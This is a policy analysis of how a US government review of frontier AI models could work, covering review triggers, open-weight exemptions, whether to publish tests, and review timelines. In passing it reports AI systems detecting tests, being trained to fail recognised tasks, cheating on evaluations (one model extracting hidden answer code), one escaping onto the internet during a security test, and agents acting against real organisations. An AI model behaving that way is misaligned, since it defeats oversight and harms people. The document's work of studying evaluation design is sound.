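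Spending is easier to predict than capability. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* cites SB 1047, a vetoed California bill that used a training-cost threshold of $100 million. If a chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, training Wren would take 25 million chip-hours. At $2 an hour, training would cost $50 million, and the bill wouldn't cover the model. At $5 an hour, training the same model would cost $125 million and exceed the threshold.

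Finally, an official can name the models to be reviewed. This is the most flexible trigger and the hardest for a developer to predict. *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) interprets the executive order to mean that the NSA Director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside body to catch mistakes. The agency may also be interested in more than the most advanced models. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in August that a top NSA official wanted access to "all" AI models. The official may not have meant that every model would be designated, but a start-up couldn't tell from the headline.

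### A public screen and a secret test

De Mooy proposes combining two triggers. The government would publish a simple screen, based on compute or capability, and update it as the technology changes. Models that met its criteria would then undergo a classified assessment. She calls compute "a screen, not a definition of risk". *Beyond Training* cites other researchers who find compute thresholds practical but accept that regulators also need capability evaluations and monitoring after release.

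If the public screen were 10^25 FLOP, Wren's developer would know before training that the government would want to test the model. Officials would then run their secret benchmarks. If Wren proved poor at hacking, they would tell the developer that it was not a covered frontier model and the full review wouldn't apply. If it did well, they would designate it as one, and the government's access period could begin.

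The screen should be set fairly low, because assessing a harmless model costs the developer only time, while a dangerous model that stays below the screen never undergoes the secret tests. De Mooy would therefore also check whether a model has changed significantly since the main training run, how widely it will be used, and whether its weights will be released.

Under this scheme, Wren's developer would know that Wren would be assessed, but not whether it would be designated. That is an improvement for a company planning a launch, but the later delay would remain uncertain. De Mooy also wants the government to publish the kinds of capability that lead to designation and the standard of evidence. The developer could then run its own hacking tests and make a reasonable guess about whether Wren would be designated.

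### Is encryption a good precedent?

De Mooy models the scheme on export controls. For decades, she writes, the US government published limits for encryption, in bits of key length, and for computing hardware, by performance. Companies could work out their obligations while the government's assessment methods stayed classified. This is good evidence that a government can publish a threshold for a sensitive technology without revealing everything it knows.

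The comparison is less useful for deciding what the threshold should be. An engineer chooses a key length when designing a product, and every extra bit doubles the number of keys an attacker has to try. Hacking ability isn't a design choice, and nobody can determine it from Wren's plans. Training compute is more like key length in this respect, but it is much less closely related to danger. A model can also gain abilities after release through further training or better tools, while an encryption product's key length stays the same after it is sold.

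Published limits didn't stop the government from acting outside them, either. A Biden-era rule would have added a category for model weights to the export-control list, but the Trump administration rescinded it in May 2025, according to an essay on the Harvard Law Review blog. A year later, the Commerce Department acted against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 through a letter to one company, Anthropic, which couldn't have looked up the threshold beforehand. The government could also bypass a public screen for AI models unless it limited its use of such letters.

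### Should open-weight models be exempt?

The framework leaves out open-weight models, according to three unnamed people familiar with the policy cited in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026). The rescinded Biden-era rule also excluded publicly released weights, as *The Open-Weight Paradox* points out.

In July, Microsoft published *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a letter making the industry's case for open weights. More than 270 companies and organisations had signed it by 3 August. Google and OpenAI signed even though they mostly offer closed models. Anthropic had not signed when Axios covered the letter on 27 July in *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026).

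The signatories argue that open models increase competition by letting start-ups and universities build on advanced AI without training it from scratch. They also warn that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure. The suspension of Fable 5, which the letter doesn't mention, is a good example. Every customer lost the model in one evening, whereas a hospital running a downloaded model on its own computers could have kept using it. An article in Just Security adds that shutting down American open-weight development would probably only lead the rest of the world to build on Chinese models.

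These are strong arguments against banning open models, but weaker ones for exempting them from testing. In *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, MacCarthy (2026) says he thinks the exemption came partly from a campaign by Nvidia and the Little Tech Association against possible restrictions on Chinese open models. He thinks the campaign was right about bans but "overshot its mark".

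The main argument against the exemption is that an open release is permanent. The industry letter concedes that developers lose control of the weights and that modified versions are hard to trace. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, point out that users can also get around the safeguards by fine-tuning the model. The developer of an open model can't switch it off and bring it back with a new classifier, as Anthropic could with Fable 5, so a review before release is the developer's only chance to act on a bad result.

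Anyone can remove an open model's safeguards, so reviewers shouldn't rely on them. They can instead test the model without its safeguards, since attackers will have that version. MacCarthy answers the objection that reviewing an open model's safeguards is pointless by noting that people can sometimes strip safeguards from closed models too. That answer is incomplete, because the company behind a closed model can block an account or repair the weakness.

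Enforcement is a harder problem. MacCarthy thinks reviews need the threat of a ban behind them, so his position is further from the industry's than it first appears. Critics reply that people around the world can copy published weights within minutes. MacCarthy answers that most users depend on download platforms such as Hugging Face or on large cloud companies, and US law can reach both. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, also thinks controls can still work after publication, but only at the right chokepoints. With an American developer, it is easiest to act before the weights are uploaded. Washington can't do this with a Chinese developer that doesn't want to take part, but it could test the model as soon as it appeared.

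Open models are still less capable than the best closed ones, as Dahlkamp and colleagues note, which might be a reason to exempt them. But if the framework has a capability threshold, it already leaves out weaker models. The exemption then changes the result only for an open model capable enough to be covered, and an irreversible release is most worrying for such a model. The exemption would also give its developer a reason to publish the weights, to avoid review.

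The exemption for open-weight models may not last. Xinhua reports, citing people familiar with the matter, that these models might face review later if they make a breakthrough in capability. That would make the policy more sensible, but their developers would need to know what counts as a breakthrough. A clearer rule would use the same threshold for open and closed models and let small developers submit their models through a simple process.

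### When does an update count as a new model?

Developers often change their models. If Wren's maker released an update every month and each one went through a full 30-day review, Wren would be under review for 360 days a year. But if only the original model needed review, the company could submit a weak version and add dangerous abilities afterwards.

Version numbers aren't enough to decide which models need review, because developers choose them. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 is a closed model that, according to MacCarthy, got onto the internet during a security test and altered another company's systems. Meta plans to release the weights of Muse Spark 1.2. Releasing the weights is a major change even if the two models turn out to be equally capable, but the version number suggests a small update.

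A limit on additional compute would be easier to apply. One of the proposals in *How to Catch a GPU* sets a separate ceiling of 10^23 FLOP for training after the main run. Wren's developer would reach it after fine-tuning on about 42 billion tokens, which would take less than 0.3% of the compute used in the original training. Many ordinary updates would exceed this ceiling, while training on a well-chosen set of hacking exercises might still stay under it.

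It would probably work better to use several signs of a significant change. An update might need a short retest if it:

- used more than a set amount of additional compute
- scored well above the reviewed version on hacking tests
- removed a safeguard or made the weights public
- gave the model important new tools or access

Only an update that did badly in the retest would need another full review. A repair that only strengthens a safeguard shouldn't have to wait, because delaying it would leave users with the weaker version. The last item on the list is there because De Mooy warns that risks increasingly come from systems in which several models share tools and information. A company could build such a system without changing any of the models in it.

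Wren's developer may not know that another company has fine-tuned the model. If a customer turns Wren into a specialised hacking tool, the customer has the information a reviewer needs, so it would make sense for the customer to submit the tool for review.

### Asking in advance

The executive order allows developers to ask officials whether a model "under development" is covered, which can reduce uncertainty. The wording seems to let Wren's developer ask before training has finished. But according to reports that Nolan cites, officials want models nearly ready for launch rather than early versions. If officials won't answer until they have tested the model, the reply may come only weeks before the planned release.

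Officials could answer some questions from a written plan, because the answers don't depend on test results. They could say how to count compute when one model learns from another, whether a planned update needs a new review, or whether releasing the weights changes the model's status. Tax authorities give advance rulings of this kind, which hold as long as the taxpayer has described the facts correctly. A ruling on Wren could state the planned compute, training methods and form of release, and lapse if the developer changed them significantly.

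Nobody can guarantee that an unfinished model will be bad at hacking when it is finished. Officials could still use an early version to give a provisional answer on whether the model will be reviewed, and say which results would change that answer.

This would help companies without contacts in Washington only if the government answered by a fixed date and published the general rule behind each ruling, with the company's name and secrets removed. The order requires neither. Informal talks aren't a reliable substitute, even for a company that can get them. OpenAI discussed GPT-5.6 with officials for about a month before its preview and was still surprised by the limits on its launch.

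## Should regulators publish the tests they use?

A developer that knows the government will review its model still has to guess what the tests will be like. Regulators can probably publish how they test and score models without much harm. They have good reasons to withhold the tasks themselves, at least while those tasks are in use. It is harder to decide whether they should publish the pass mark.

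### Six things a regulator could disclose

Suppose officials want to know whether Heron, the imaginary model from earlier sections, can break into a company's network. The table below uses invented details to show what they could publish.

| What officials publish | What Heron's developer learns | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Risk areas | Officials will test hacking and help with biological weapons | Small, though people can see which dangers are missing from the list |
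| Methods | Heron gets standard hacking tools, a simulated network and 100 million tokens per attempt | The developer prepares Heron for this set-up and neglects others |
| Scoring rules | Heron makes ten attempts, and only full takeovers count | The developer works on whatever changes the score most cheaply |
| Pass mark | Three or more takeovers lead to restrictions | The developer aims just below the limit, and adversaries learn what worries the government |
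| Sample tasks | One complete network, with a solution | Heron learns to handle this kind of network and little else |
| Full tasks | The exact networks in the official test | The score loses most of its meaning, and attackers can practise |

A regulator can publish some details of its testing and withhold others. China publishes a pass mark for companies' own tests but not the questions its officials ask. In the United States, the public knows very little about the benchmarks except that they measure cyber capabilities.

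Methods may be the most useful of the six to a developer. If Heron's developer didn't know the officials' token limit and tested Heron with far fewer tokens, the official result could surprise the developer even if both tests used the same network.

### The case for secrecy

Reviewers keep tests private mainly so that developers can't train their models on the tasks. This can also happen by accident, because developers train models on huge amounts of text from the web, and a task posted online may end up in the training data of many later models. Researchers call this contamination.

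Publishing a test can make a model look more or less dangerous, depending on what the test measures. If Heron has memorised the solution to a hacking task, it will look more dangerous than it is, and officials might hold back a safe model. A developer that wants to avoid restrictions would prefer to train Heron to fail the tasks it recognises. In a test of safeguards, memorising the questions makes Heron look safer, because it could learn to refuse 500 known requests and still answer them when they are reworded.

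There is good evidence of contamination in ordinary benchmarks. SWE-bench Verified, one of the best-known coding tests, consists of 500 real problems from public software projects. In 2025 Shanchao Liang and colleagues gave models only the description of a problem and asked which file contained the fault. The best model was right up to 76% of the time. On projects outside the benchmark, the figure was at most 53%. The fame of the benchmark's projects could explain some of the difference, but it is hard to explain all of it without some memorisation.

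In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the programming test SWE-bench Verified. It had found that every leading model it checked could reproduce the original human solution, or specific details of the problem, for at least some tasks. A high score no longer clearly showed whether a model could program or had seen the answers.

Published answers can help a model during a test even if it never trained on them. CAISI reported in late 2025 that models with internet access had looked up published walkthroughs of hacking challenges during its evaluations. Testers can cut off internet access, but then they may miss what the model could do for an attacker who has internet access.

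Some recent models can also detect when they are being tested and may then behave differently. Keeping the tasks secret doesn't solve this problem.

Publication can also help attackers directly. A realistic hacking task may include a working attack on real software, and a biology task may show which step amateurs usually get wrong. This argument applies only to some tests. Publishing a test of whether a chatbot discriminates against job applicants, for example, would not make anyone more dangerous.

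Tests are also hard to keep secret. If officials test Heron on the developer's computers, the developer could read the tasks in its logs, which is why the European Commission can make a developer switch off logging. A contractor or former employee might also pass tasks on. Officials may not notice a leak, and would then compare a company that has seen the test with one that hasn't.

### The case for disclosure

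Heron's developer could use published tests to find weaknesses months before launch, while it still had time to fix them properly. This matters in the US framework because officials reportedly want to review models that are nearly ready for release. A developer that first learns of a weakness at that point has to either delay the release or rush the repair.

Outsiders can also find mistakes in published tests. When OpenAI examined 138 of the harder SWE-bench Verified tasks, which were public, it found that at least 59% had flawed checks that could reject correct solutions. An official hacking test could have similar flaws, and a dangerous model might then fail it despite being able to hack. If the test were secret, only the testers could notice the flaws.

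Economists have made the same complaint about bank regulation. Kupiec argues in *A regulatory stress test to-do list* that outsiders can't check the accuracy of the models regulators use to test banks, because regulators keep them confidential. The paper uses data from the 2008 financial crisis to show how these models, if inaccurate, could lead banks to put their resources in the wrong places.

The remaining argument for publishing is fairness between companies. If the handful of companies at the August briefing that Nolan's source described learned how the tests work, they have an advantage over competitors that must guess. Officials could remove most of that advantage by publishing the methods, without revealing any of the tasks.

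### Lazear's speeding drivers

In *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test* (2006), the economist Lazear compared exams with the policing of speeding. Police can't watch every road. If they keep their positions secret, drivers face a small chance of a fine everywhere. If they announce their positions, drivers slow down there and speed on all the other roads. Which policy works better depends on how much drivers gain from speeding. Lazear concludes that teachers should announce exactly what is on the test when pupils find learning very hard, but that a vaguer standard works better for those who learn easily.

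The same reasoning applies to a model review. Suppose Heron has 100 possible faults and officials have time to test for only 10. They charge the developer a penalty of 1,000 for each fault they find. If they choose the 10 at random and keep the choice secret, the expected penalty for leaving any one fault in place is

(10 ÷ 100) × 1,000 = 100

If each fix costs 50, the developer fixes all 100 faults, because that costs 5,000 and leaving them all would lead to 10 penalties totalling 10,000. If officials announced the 10 tests, the developer would fix the 10 faults they check for and leave the other 90, so secrecy is better in this case.

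If each fix costs 150, the developer fixes nothing, because the repairs would cost 15,000 and the penalties are still 10,000. Announcing the tests now works better, because the developer will fix the 10 announced faults for 150 each to avoid a certain penalty of 1,000 each.

| Cost of each fix | Faults fixed if the tests are secret | Faults fixed if the tests are announced |
|---|---|---|
| Below 100 | 100 | 10 |
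| Between 100 and 1,000 | 0 | 10 |
| Above 1,000 | 0 | 0 |

Real faults don't all cost the same to fix. If 30 of them cost 50 each and the other 70 cost 150 each, secrecy gets 30 fixed and an announcement gets 10. Secrecy does better as long as more than 10 of the faults are cheap to fix, even if most are expensive.

Officials could also add six tests. With 16 secret tests, the expected penalty per fault rises to 160, so the developer fixes all 100 faults even if each costs 150 to fix. At that cost, adding the tests would achieve much more than an announcement.

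Finally, officials could announce 5 tests and secretly choose the other 5 from the remaining 95 faults. The expected penalty for each unannounced fault is then about 53. If a fix costs 50, the developer fixes everything. If it costs 150, the developer fixes only the 5 announced faults, but would fix none under full secrecy. This mixed policy is a useful hedge for officials who don't know what repairs cost, but it can do worse than full secrecy. If a fix costs 60, the developer fixes only 5 faults under the mixed policy and all 100 under full secrecy.

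### Where AI differs from speeding

In this example, the developer knows what all 100 faults are. Real developers don't know all their models' faults, and a secret test can't motivate them to repair a fault they have never thought of. That is a good reason to publish at least the risk areas.

The example also assumes that training Heron to pass a test fixes the underlying fault. Drivers who know where the police are do slow down there, but Heron might learn the answers to the 10 announced tests and keep the faults, in which case announcing the tests fixes nothing. Training a model to resist one trick also sometimes helps it resist similar ones, so the announcement could instead fix more than 10 faults. The result probably depends on how the developer trains Heron, and officials may not be able to tell from the score which one they got.

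The penalty also differs, because a review usually ends in one decision about the release, however many faults the testers find. Suppose each fix costs 50 and the developer loses 1,000 in total if the testers find any fault. Under secrecy, the developer would have to spend 5,000 to fix all 100 faults, so it fixes nothing. If officials announce the 10 tests, it spends 500 and passes. But if a failed review costs the developer more than 5,000, fixing all 100 faults under secrecy is again worthwhile. A company with a valuable launch at stake may well face a loss that large, although under a voluntary framework it could also decline the review.

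The biggest difference is that people who defend networks want hacking ability, so removing it would make Heron less useful to them. The US uses benchmarks of this ability to decide which models count as covered, so the developer may have nothing it wants to fix. Lazear's reasoning is more helpful for tests of safeguards, where officials and most customers want the same repairs.

### Banks that are too cautious

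Secret tests can also discourage companies from doing useful things. *Model Secrecy and Stress Tests* (Leitner and Williams, 2023) studies this problem in banking. In a stress test, a regulator uses models to estimate how much a bank would lose in a severe recession. These models are equations, not AI models like Heron.

Banks know more than the regulator about the risks of their assets, but they want to take more risk than is good for society. If the regulator reveals its models, a bank can look for assets whose risk the models underestimate and buy too many of them. If the regulator keeps the models secret, a bank may avoid a good asset because it fears the models will overestimate its risk.

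For example, suppose a bank would earn 10 from a loan that is also good for society. It thinks there is a 10% chance that the regulator's secret model will overstate the risk and make the bank fail the test, which would cost it 200. The expected cost is 20, so the bank doesn't make the loan. The regulator could reveal the model, or it could make the test easier so that the chance of failing falls to 4%. With the easier test, the expected cost would be 8, and the bank would lend even though the model was still secret.

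This second solution works less well if banks are very different. Another bank, which might lose only 50 by failing, was already willing to make the loan, and an easier test would encourage it to take bad risks too. Leitner and Williams find that if banks differ a lot and must all meet the same pass mark, revealing the models is better than keeping them secret.

The regulator can also reveal part of a model. Duke University's *Model Secrecy and Stress Tests* (2020), a plain-language account of the two economists' work, describes a regulator that promises to tell a bank whenever the regulator's model gives an asset a particularly high value. The bank takes this as a sign that it can safely invest. If it hears nothing, it infers that the model values the asset less highly and avoids it. This discourages risky investments without making the whole test harder, although banks may buy too much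 of the assets they are told about.

Whether this is worth doing depends on how much a bank suffers from failing the test. In the paper's analysis, the best policy is an easy test with no disclosure if the bank suffers a lot, and a hard test with partial disclosure if it suffers little.

AI developers may be too cautious for the same reason. Heron's developer might remove the model's ability to help companies find flaws in their own software because it can't tell how a secret test would treat that ability. Developers also differ in how much a failed review would hurt them. A start-up might not survive a long delay to its only product, while Google has many others. Leitner and Williams favour disclosure when companies differ in this way but must meet the same limit. However, their argument assumes that the company understands the risks better than the regulator. Heron's developer knows more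 about how it trained Heron, but the NSA may know more about what a skilled attacker could do with the model.

Since 2019 the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, has published how its stress-test models treat some imaginary loan portfolios. According to Duke University's account, too many banks might copy these portfolios because they know how the regulator will score them. Similarly, if regulators publish a few sample networks as practice tasks, AI developers that all train on them could end up with the same weaknesses.

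### The Federal Reserve publishes its models

The Federal Reserve has now gone much further. It uses stress tests to help decide how much capital each large bank must have to absorb losses. It used to describe its models only broadly. In 2019 it began releasing more detail, but it still didn't reveal them fully. Daniel Tarullo, then a Fed governor, had said in 2016 that with full disclosure banks would "optimize portfolio characteristics based on the parameters of the model".

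In December 2024, the Fed announced that it would revise its bank stress tests, and banking groups sued it that month for more transparency. On 24 October 2025, it proposed to publish the models behind the tests, and the next month it formally invited public comment in *Enhanced Transparency and Public Accountability of the Supervisory Stress Test Models* (2025). A Federal Reserve staff memo, *Proposals to enhance the transparency and public accountability* (2025), lists what banks would see, including the models' equations, coefficients and limitations, and the alternatives that staff had considered.

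Michelle Bowman, the Fed's vice chair for supervision, said that its stress-test programme had suffered from "limited transparency" and large swings from year to year, and called it disappointing that a lawsuit had been necessary (ABA Banking Journal, 2025). She also argued that public comment would make the models more reliable. In *Fed's Stress-Test Transparency Proposals Seen as 'Step in the Right Direction'* (Hintze, 2026), she adds that secrecy makes it hard for banks to plan their capital and may produce requirements that don't match their risks.

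Michael Barr, a Fed governor who had held Bowman's job before her, voted against the proposal. He had already compared publication to "handing out the questions to the test in advance". Barr (2025), in *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability*, gives ten objections, and several of them apply to AI tests:

- Banks will move into assets whose risk the published models underestimate, or make themselves look safer just for the test.
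- The models will become outdated, because every significant change has to go through a long public process.
- Banks will complain about anything that raises their capital requirements and ignore mistakes in their favour, so the tests will gradually become easier.
- Banks will rely on the Fed's models and put less effort into finding risks themselves.
- The Fed can't take the details back if publication turns out to be a mistake.

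Randal Quarles, another former vice chair, had already answered the first objection in 2018. He accepted that some banks might try to game a more open test, but thought supervisors could catch them through regular examinations. This answer is reasonable for banks, which the Fed supervises all year, but weaker for AI, since the US government may have access to a model for 30 days or less before trusted partners get it. AI reviewers would need to see how the developer had trained the model, or test it with new tasks, to tell whether it had really improved or the developer had gamed the test.

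The two sides disagree mainly about how much gaming publication would cause, and neither has a good estimate. Barr notes that the Fed accepted in its own proposal that gaming would increase, but didn't try to measure how much this would lower capital. He calculated that changes to three groups of models would have raised projected capital by about $115 billion, but that figure reflects the Fed's choice of less cautious models. It isn't evidence against publication, because the Fed could have made the same choice in secret.

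There is some early evidence for his worry about one-sided comments. Banking groups welcomed the chance to see the 2026 scenario, the imaginary recession in the test, and then called parts of it "overly severe and implausible", according to Hintze. Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Maxine Waters applied pressure from the other side. In an April 2026 letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), they urged the Fed to withdraw the proposals and overhaul its models, arguing that the changes would dismantle protections created after the 2008 crisis. But banks still have a much more direct interest than most of the public in going through the equations every year.

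There is also evidence that the comment process delays updates. The Fed ran the 2026 test mostly with the 2025 models while it considered comments (Federal Reserve (2026)). It also kept banks' capital requirements unchanged until 2027. Barr (2026), in *Statements on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension*, dissented because this froze the requirements at "outdated levels", and said he had expected the comment process to cause stagnation. But this was a transitional year in which the public could comment on all the models at once, so later delays may be shorter.

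The Fed finalised the changes on 30 September 2026 (Federal Reserve, 2026). Campbell (2026) reports in *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios* that the vote was 6 to 1. 鲍 gives the most detailed account, in *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革*, and says that Barr was again the only opponent. The Fed will ask for comments each year on its scenarios and on significant changes to its models. It will also average each bank's results over two years, starting in 2028 so that the average uses only models the public has been able to comment on. The Fed expects these changes to roughly halve yearly swings in capital requirements without changing their overall level much.

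Public comments influenced the result. *Fed's Bowman previews new twists in stress test reforms* (Campbell, 2026) reports that Bowman described two new provisions based on those comments less than two weeks before the vote. It is too early to know whether banks will game the published models. Christopher Appel, a former Fed official now at the advocacy group Better Markets, already thinks the Fed should stop using stress tests to set capital requirements, calling them an increasingly hollow exercise. He would rather use them as a flexible way to find weaknesses.

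Under the final rules, banks with large trading businesses will face two different market shocks each year, and the one that causes the larger loss will count. A bank therefore can't do well by preparing for only one. AI testers could borrow this idea by running Heron on two kinds of network and using the more worrying result.

The Fed's timetable would be harder to copy. Under the proposal, it would publish draft scenarios by 15 October, final ones by 15 February and the model documentation by 15 May, according to the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell (2025). If AI testers spent seven months consulting on each new hacking task, many tasks would be too easy by the time they were ready. They could reasonably consult once a year on methods and scoring, and change the tasks whenever they needed to. The Fed's decision also only weakly supports publishing hacking tasks, because nobody can use a stress-test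 equation to attack a bank's computers.

### How developers learn about the tests now

AI developers already get information about government tests in several ways, but most of it is either very general or private.

Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security* (Executive Office of the President, 2026), doesn't define the assessments that agencies are to share with developers "as appropriate". An assessment could be Heron's score, an explanation of where it succeeded, or a full record of its attempts. Officials could also share more with one company than with another.

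Public guidance gives developers more equal access to information. In January 2026, CAISI and its parent body NIST released draft guidance on running automated benchmark tests of language models. It covers how to choose a suitable benchmark, run it and report the results. An earlier NIST draft explains how developers can manage the risk that people will misuse their models. Heron's developer can use these documents to improve its own testing, but they don't reveal the contents of the classified benchmarks or the score that would lead to designation.

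Britain has also released some of the software. In 2024, UK AISI published Inspect, a free program for testing AI models. A test in Inspect has a set of tasks, instructions and tools for the model, and a rule for scoring its answers. The institute also helps maintain a public collection of ready-made tests, including hacking challenges. Heron's developer can run these tests, inspect the code and report mistakes, but the institute keeps its most sensitive tasks private. Those tasks may be much harder, and the testers may give Heron better tools, so the official results may differ from the developer's.

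Companies seem to get the most detailed information through direct contact, as when CAISI helped Anthropic repair its safeguards. This kind of help doesn't require publishing a dangerous trick, and it works well for a company that already has an agreement with CAISI. A start-up without one may have to rely on the public guidance.

The government could share much of this more widely with little downside. After a company fixes a problem, CAISI could describe the general kind of weakness to every developer, without naming the company or giving the exact prompts. A developer with no contacts in Washington could then check its own model for the same problem.

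### Public methods and held-out tasks

The usual compromise is to publish the methods but keep the test tasks secret. De Mooy's proposal to combine a public screen with a classified assessment is similar. For Heron, officials could publish the risk areas, tools, token limits, scoring rules and a few sample networks. They would then test Heron on different networks of the same kind.

This keeps most of the benefits of disclosure, because Heron's developer can prepare, competitors get the same information, and outsiders can criticise the method. It also helps officials detect training to the test. Suppose Heron refuses 80 of 100 dangerous requests in the public sample, but only 55 of 100 in a held-out set of similar difficulty. That 25-point gap is about four times the standard error, so it is very unlikely to be chance. With only 20 requests in each set, the same gap would be less than twice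 the standard error, and officials should be much more careful about accusing the developer.

For a hacking test, officials should compare Heron's scores on the public and unpublished networks. If it does much better on the public ones, its developer may have trained it on them, perhaps by accident. If it does much worse on them, someone may have taught it to fail the tasks it recognises. Officials also need to know that the two sets are equally hard. They can check this by running several older models on both, ideally ones whose training ended before the public tasks appeared.

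The public can't find mistakes in held-out tasks, so a few independent experts with security clearance should try them and confirm that a correct solution gets full marks. Testers could also replace the tasks every six months or so and publish the old ones. Outsiders could then find errors in the old tasks, and developers could practice on them. A task that contains a real attack should stay secret until companies have fixed the software it exploits, and some biology tasks should probably never be published.

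Replacing tasks is expensive, because experts have to build each simulated network and make sure it works. It also makes scores from different years harder to compare. But a fixed secret test becomes less reliable as more people see it, and developers can learn about it from repeated results even if nobody leaks anything. If Heron's developer could submit 50 slightly different versions and get a score for each, it could choose the one that happened to do best. Officials should limit how many versions a company can submit, and describe in detail the kind of weakness they found without revealing the exact question.

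Publishing the pass mark also becomes safer under these conditions. Suppose three or more takeovers in ten attempts lead to restrictions, and Heron's developer aims just below that by getting the model's true success rate down to 20%. Heron would still have about a 32% chance of reaching three by luck. At a true rate of 10%, that chance would fall to about 7%. A developer that knows the pass mark but not the tasks therefore has a good reason to leave a safety margin.

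Officials may still have to keep a hacking threshold secret if publishing it would reveal to an adversary which attacks worry them most. In that case, they could publish a lower score and guarantee that no model scoring below it will be designated, like the green light in Leitner and Williams. Developers of weaker models could then plan their launches, and officials would reveal little about the real threshold.

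## How quickly can a model be reviewed without missing dangers?

Testers can run a first set of automated checks on a model in a few days. A thorough review takes about four weeks, and can take longer if a result is worrying. But some of the work can happen before the model is finished, so a review can be thorough even if the wait before launch is short. It also matters what happens when time runs out, because American drug regulators may have made worse decisions just before their deadlines.

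### The work in a review

UK AISI described three levels of testing in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* (2024). The lightest consists of automated tests, which take a few days, or one to two weeks with quality checks and a report. If those suggest a jump in a dangerous ability, staff test the model by hand and develop new attacks, which takes another one to two weeks. The most intensive level, which can take several weeks, includes full probing by experts and sometimes studies of how much the model helps people with a task, compared with ordinary internet search. These figures are only a rough guide, because they are two years old and the institute called the three levels an ideal it was working towards.

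| Task | What testers do | Can it start early or run in parallel? |
|---|---|---|
| Secure access | Prepare accounts, clearances and isolated computers | Yes, months ahead |
| Automated tests | Run the model on many tasks and score the results | Yes; many attempts can run at once, and testers can practise on earlier versions |
| Expert probing | Have specialists in fields such as hacking see how far they get with the model | Partly; they can get to know an earlier version |
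| Safeguard testing | Try to get past the model's refusals and classifiers | Alongside expert probing, once the safeguards are nearly final |
| Analysis | Read the records, look for errors and cheating | It can start as results arrive, but it finishes late |
| Retesting | Check that a repair works | No, because the repair has to exist first |

Suppose, using invented numbers, that for Heron, the imaginary model from earlier sections, access takes 3 days to set up, automated tests 4, expert probing 10, safeguard testing 10, analysis 4 and retesting 5. If the testers do one task after another, the review takes 36 days. If the experts and the safeguard testers work at the same time, it takes 26. Officials could also set up access in advance, begin the safeguard tests on the first day and let the experts practise on an earlier version, so that the experts need only 4 days with the final one.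 The review then takes 19 days, plus any time the developer needs for repairs.

Starting a review early helps only if the version tested resembles the one the public gets. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) warn in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that a model may change significantly in the last 20 business days before release. Officials could repeat a sample of the tests on the final version and rerun the full set only if the scores had changed. The US framework reportedly calls for nearly finished models, which avoids the problem but loses much of the time an early start would save.

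Weakening secure access is a bad way to speed up a review. UK AISI disclosed this year that AI agents in one of its routine cyber evaluations had taken sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations, and it has since changed the security of its tests. Developers can do some of the preparation themselves. In *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security*, Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) advise them to consider which staff will need security clearances for the classified tests. A company that waits until its model is ready could lose weeks.

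More computers can speed up automated tests, because ten attempts run at the same time on ten copies of a simulated network take about as long as one. UK AISI has released a tool that stops a test once the estimate is precise enough and uses the computing power where the result is still uncertain. But more computers don't help much with a study of human volunteers, who need time to do the tasks.

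Analysis is also hard to speed up. In July, UK AISI reported finding models cheating in all of its evaluations of cyber capabilities. Somebody has to check whether a model got a high score by hacking the target or by exploiting a fault in the test.

### How long testers have had

Evaluators outside the companies have usually had between a few days and three weeks to test a model before its release. The figures below come from *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, a collection of published access times that an AI model researched and the blogger miclchen spot-checked. It mostly quotes developers' and evaluators' own reports. METR, an independent group that measures what AI models can do on their own, had the longest recent access, receiving GPT-5 four weeks before its release.

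| Model | Evaluator | Time |
|---|---|---|
| o1-preview (September 2024) | METR | 6 days |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) | METR | Mostly a single week |
| GPT-4.5 (February 2025) | METR | 7 days, with an earlier version |
| o3 and o4-mini (April 2025) | METR | 15 days according to OpenAI, three weeks according to METR |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | METR | Three weeks of work |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025) | UK AISI | Less than a week |
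| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (November 2025) | METR | Two weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | UK AISI, CAISI | 8 days for UK AISI, a one-week window for CAISI |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | UK AISI, CAISI | 3 working days for UK AISI, a one-week window for CAISI |
| GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | SecureBio, which tests for biological risks | 8 days, with two earlier versions |

These access periods may not be typical, because many companies never publish how long evaluators had access. Some evaluators get no early access. UK AISI had none to Claude Mythos 5.1, which went to approved partners on 1 September. According to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, it was the first Anthropic model the institute did not get early access to.

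Under the EU's Code of Practice, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most systemic risks and testing methods. Only METR's access to GPT-5 was about that long, and METR worked actively for three weeks of it. UK AISI had access to Claude Opus 4.6 for less than a sixth of the 20 days.

Apollo Research got its first version of Opus 4.6 twelve days before launch and decided not to give a formal assessment because it expected the necessary experiments to take significant time. METR noted that it had evaluated o3 and o4-mini in "only three weeks". Charnock and colleagues write that evaluators with three weeks or less usually can't design new tests, adapt old ones, build tools for a particular model or rerun failed tests. They can find obvious weaknesses but can't be very confident that there aren't less obvious ones. It's harder to tell what CAISI has had to skip, because the administration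 reportedly told it to stop publishing assessments.

Extra days don't solve every problem. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, it tried to estimate the model's "time horizon", which is how long a human would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in the same way. In one task it extracted hidden code that contained the expected answer. The estimated time horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure, over 270 hours if it counted cheating as success, and 71 hours (with a range from 13 to 11,400) if it threw those attempts out. METR didn't consider any of these estimates robust. It still judged that Sol wasn't far ahead of other models, relying partly on scores that OpenAI had shared.

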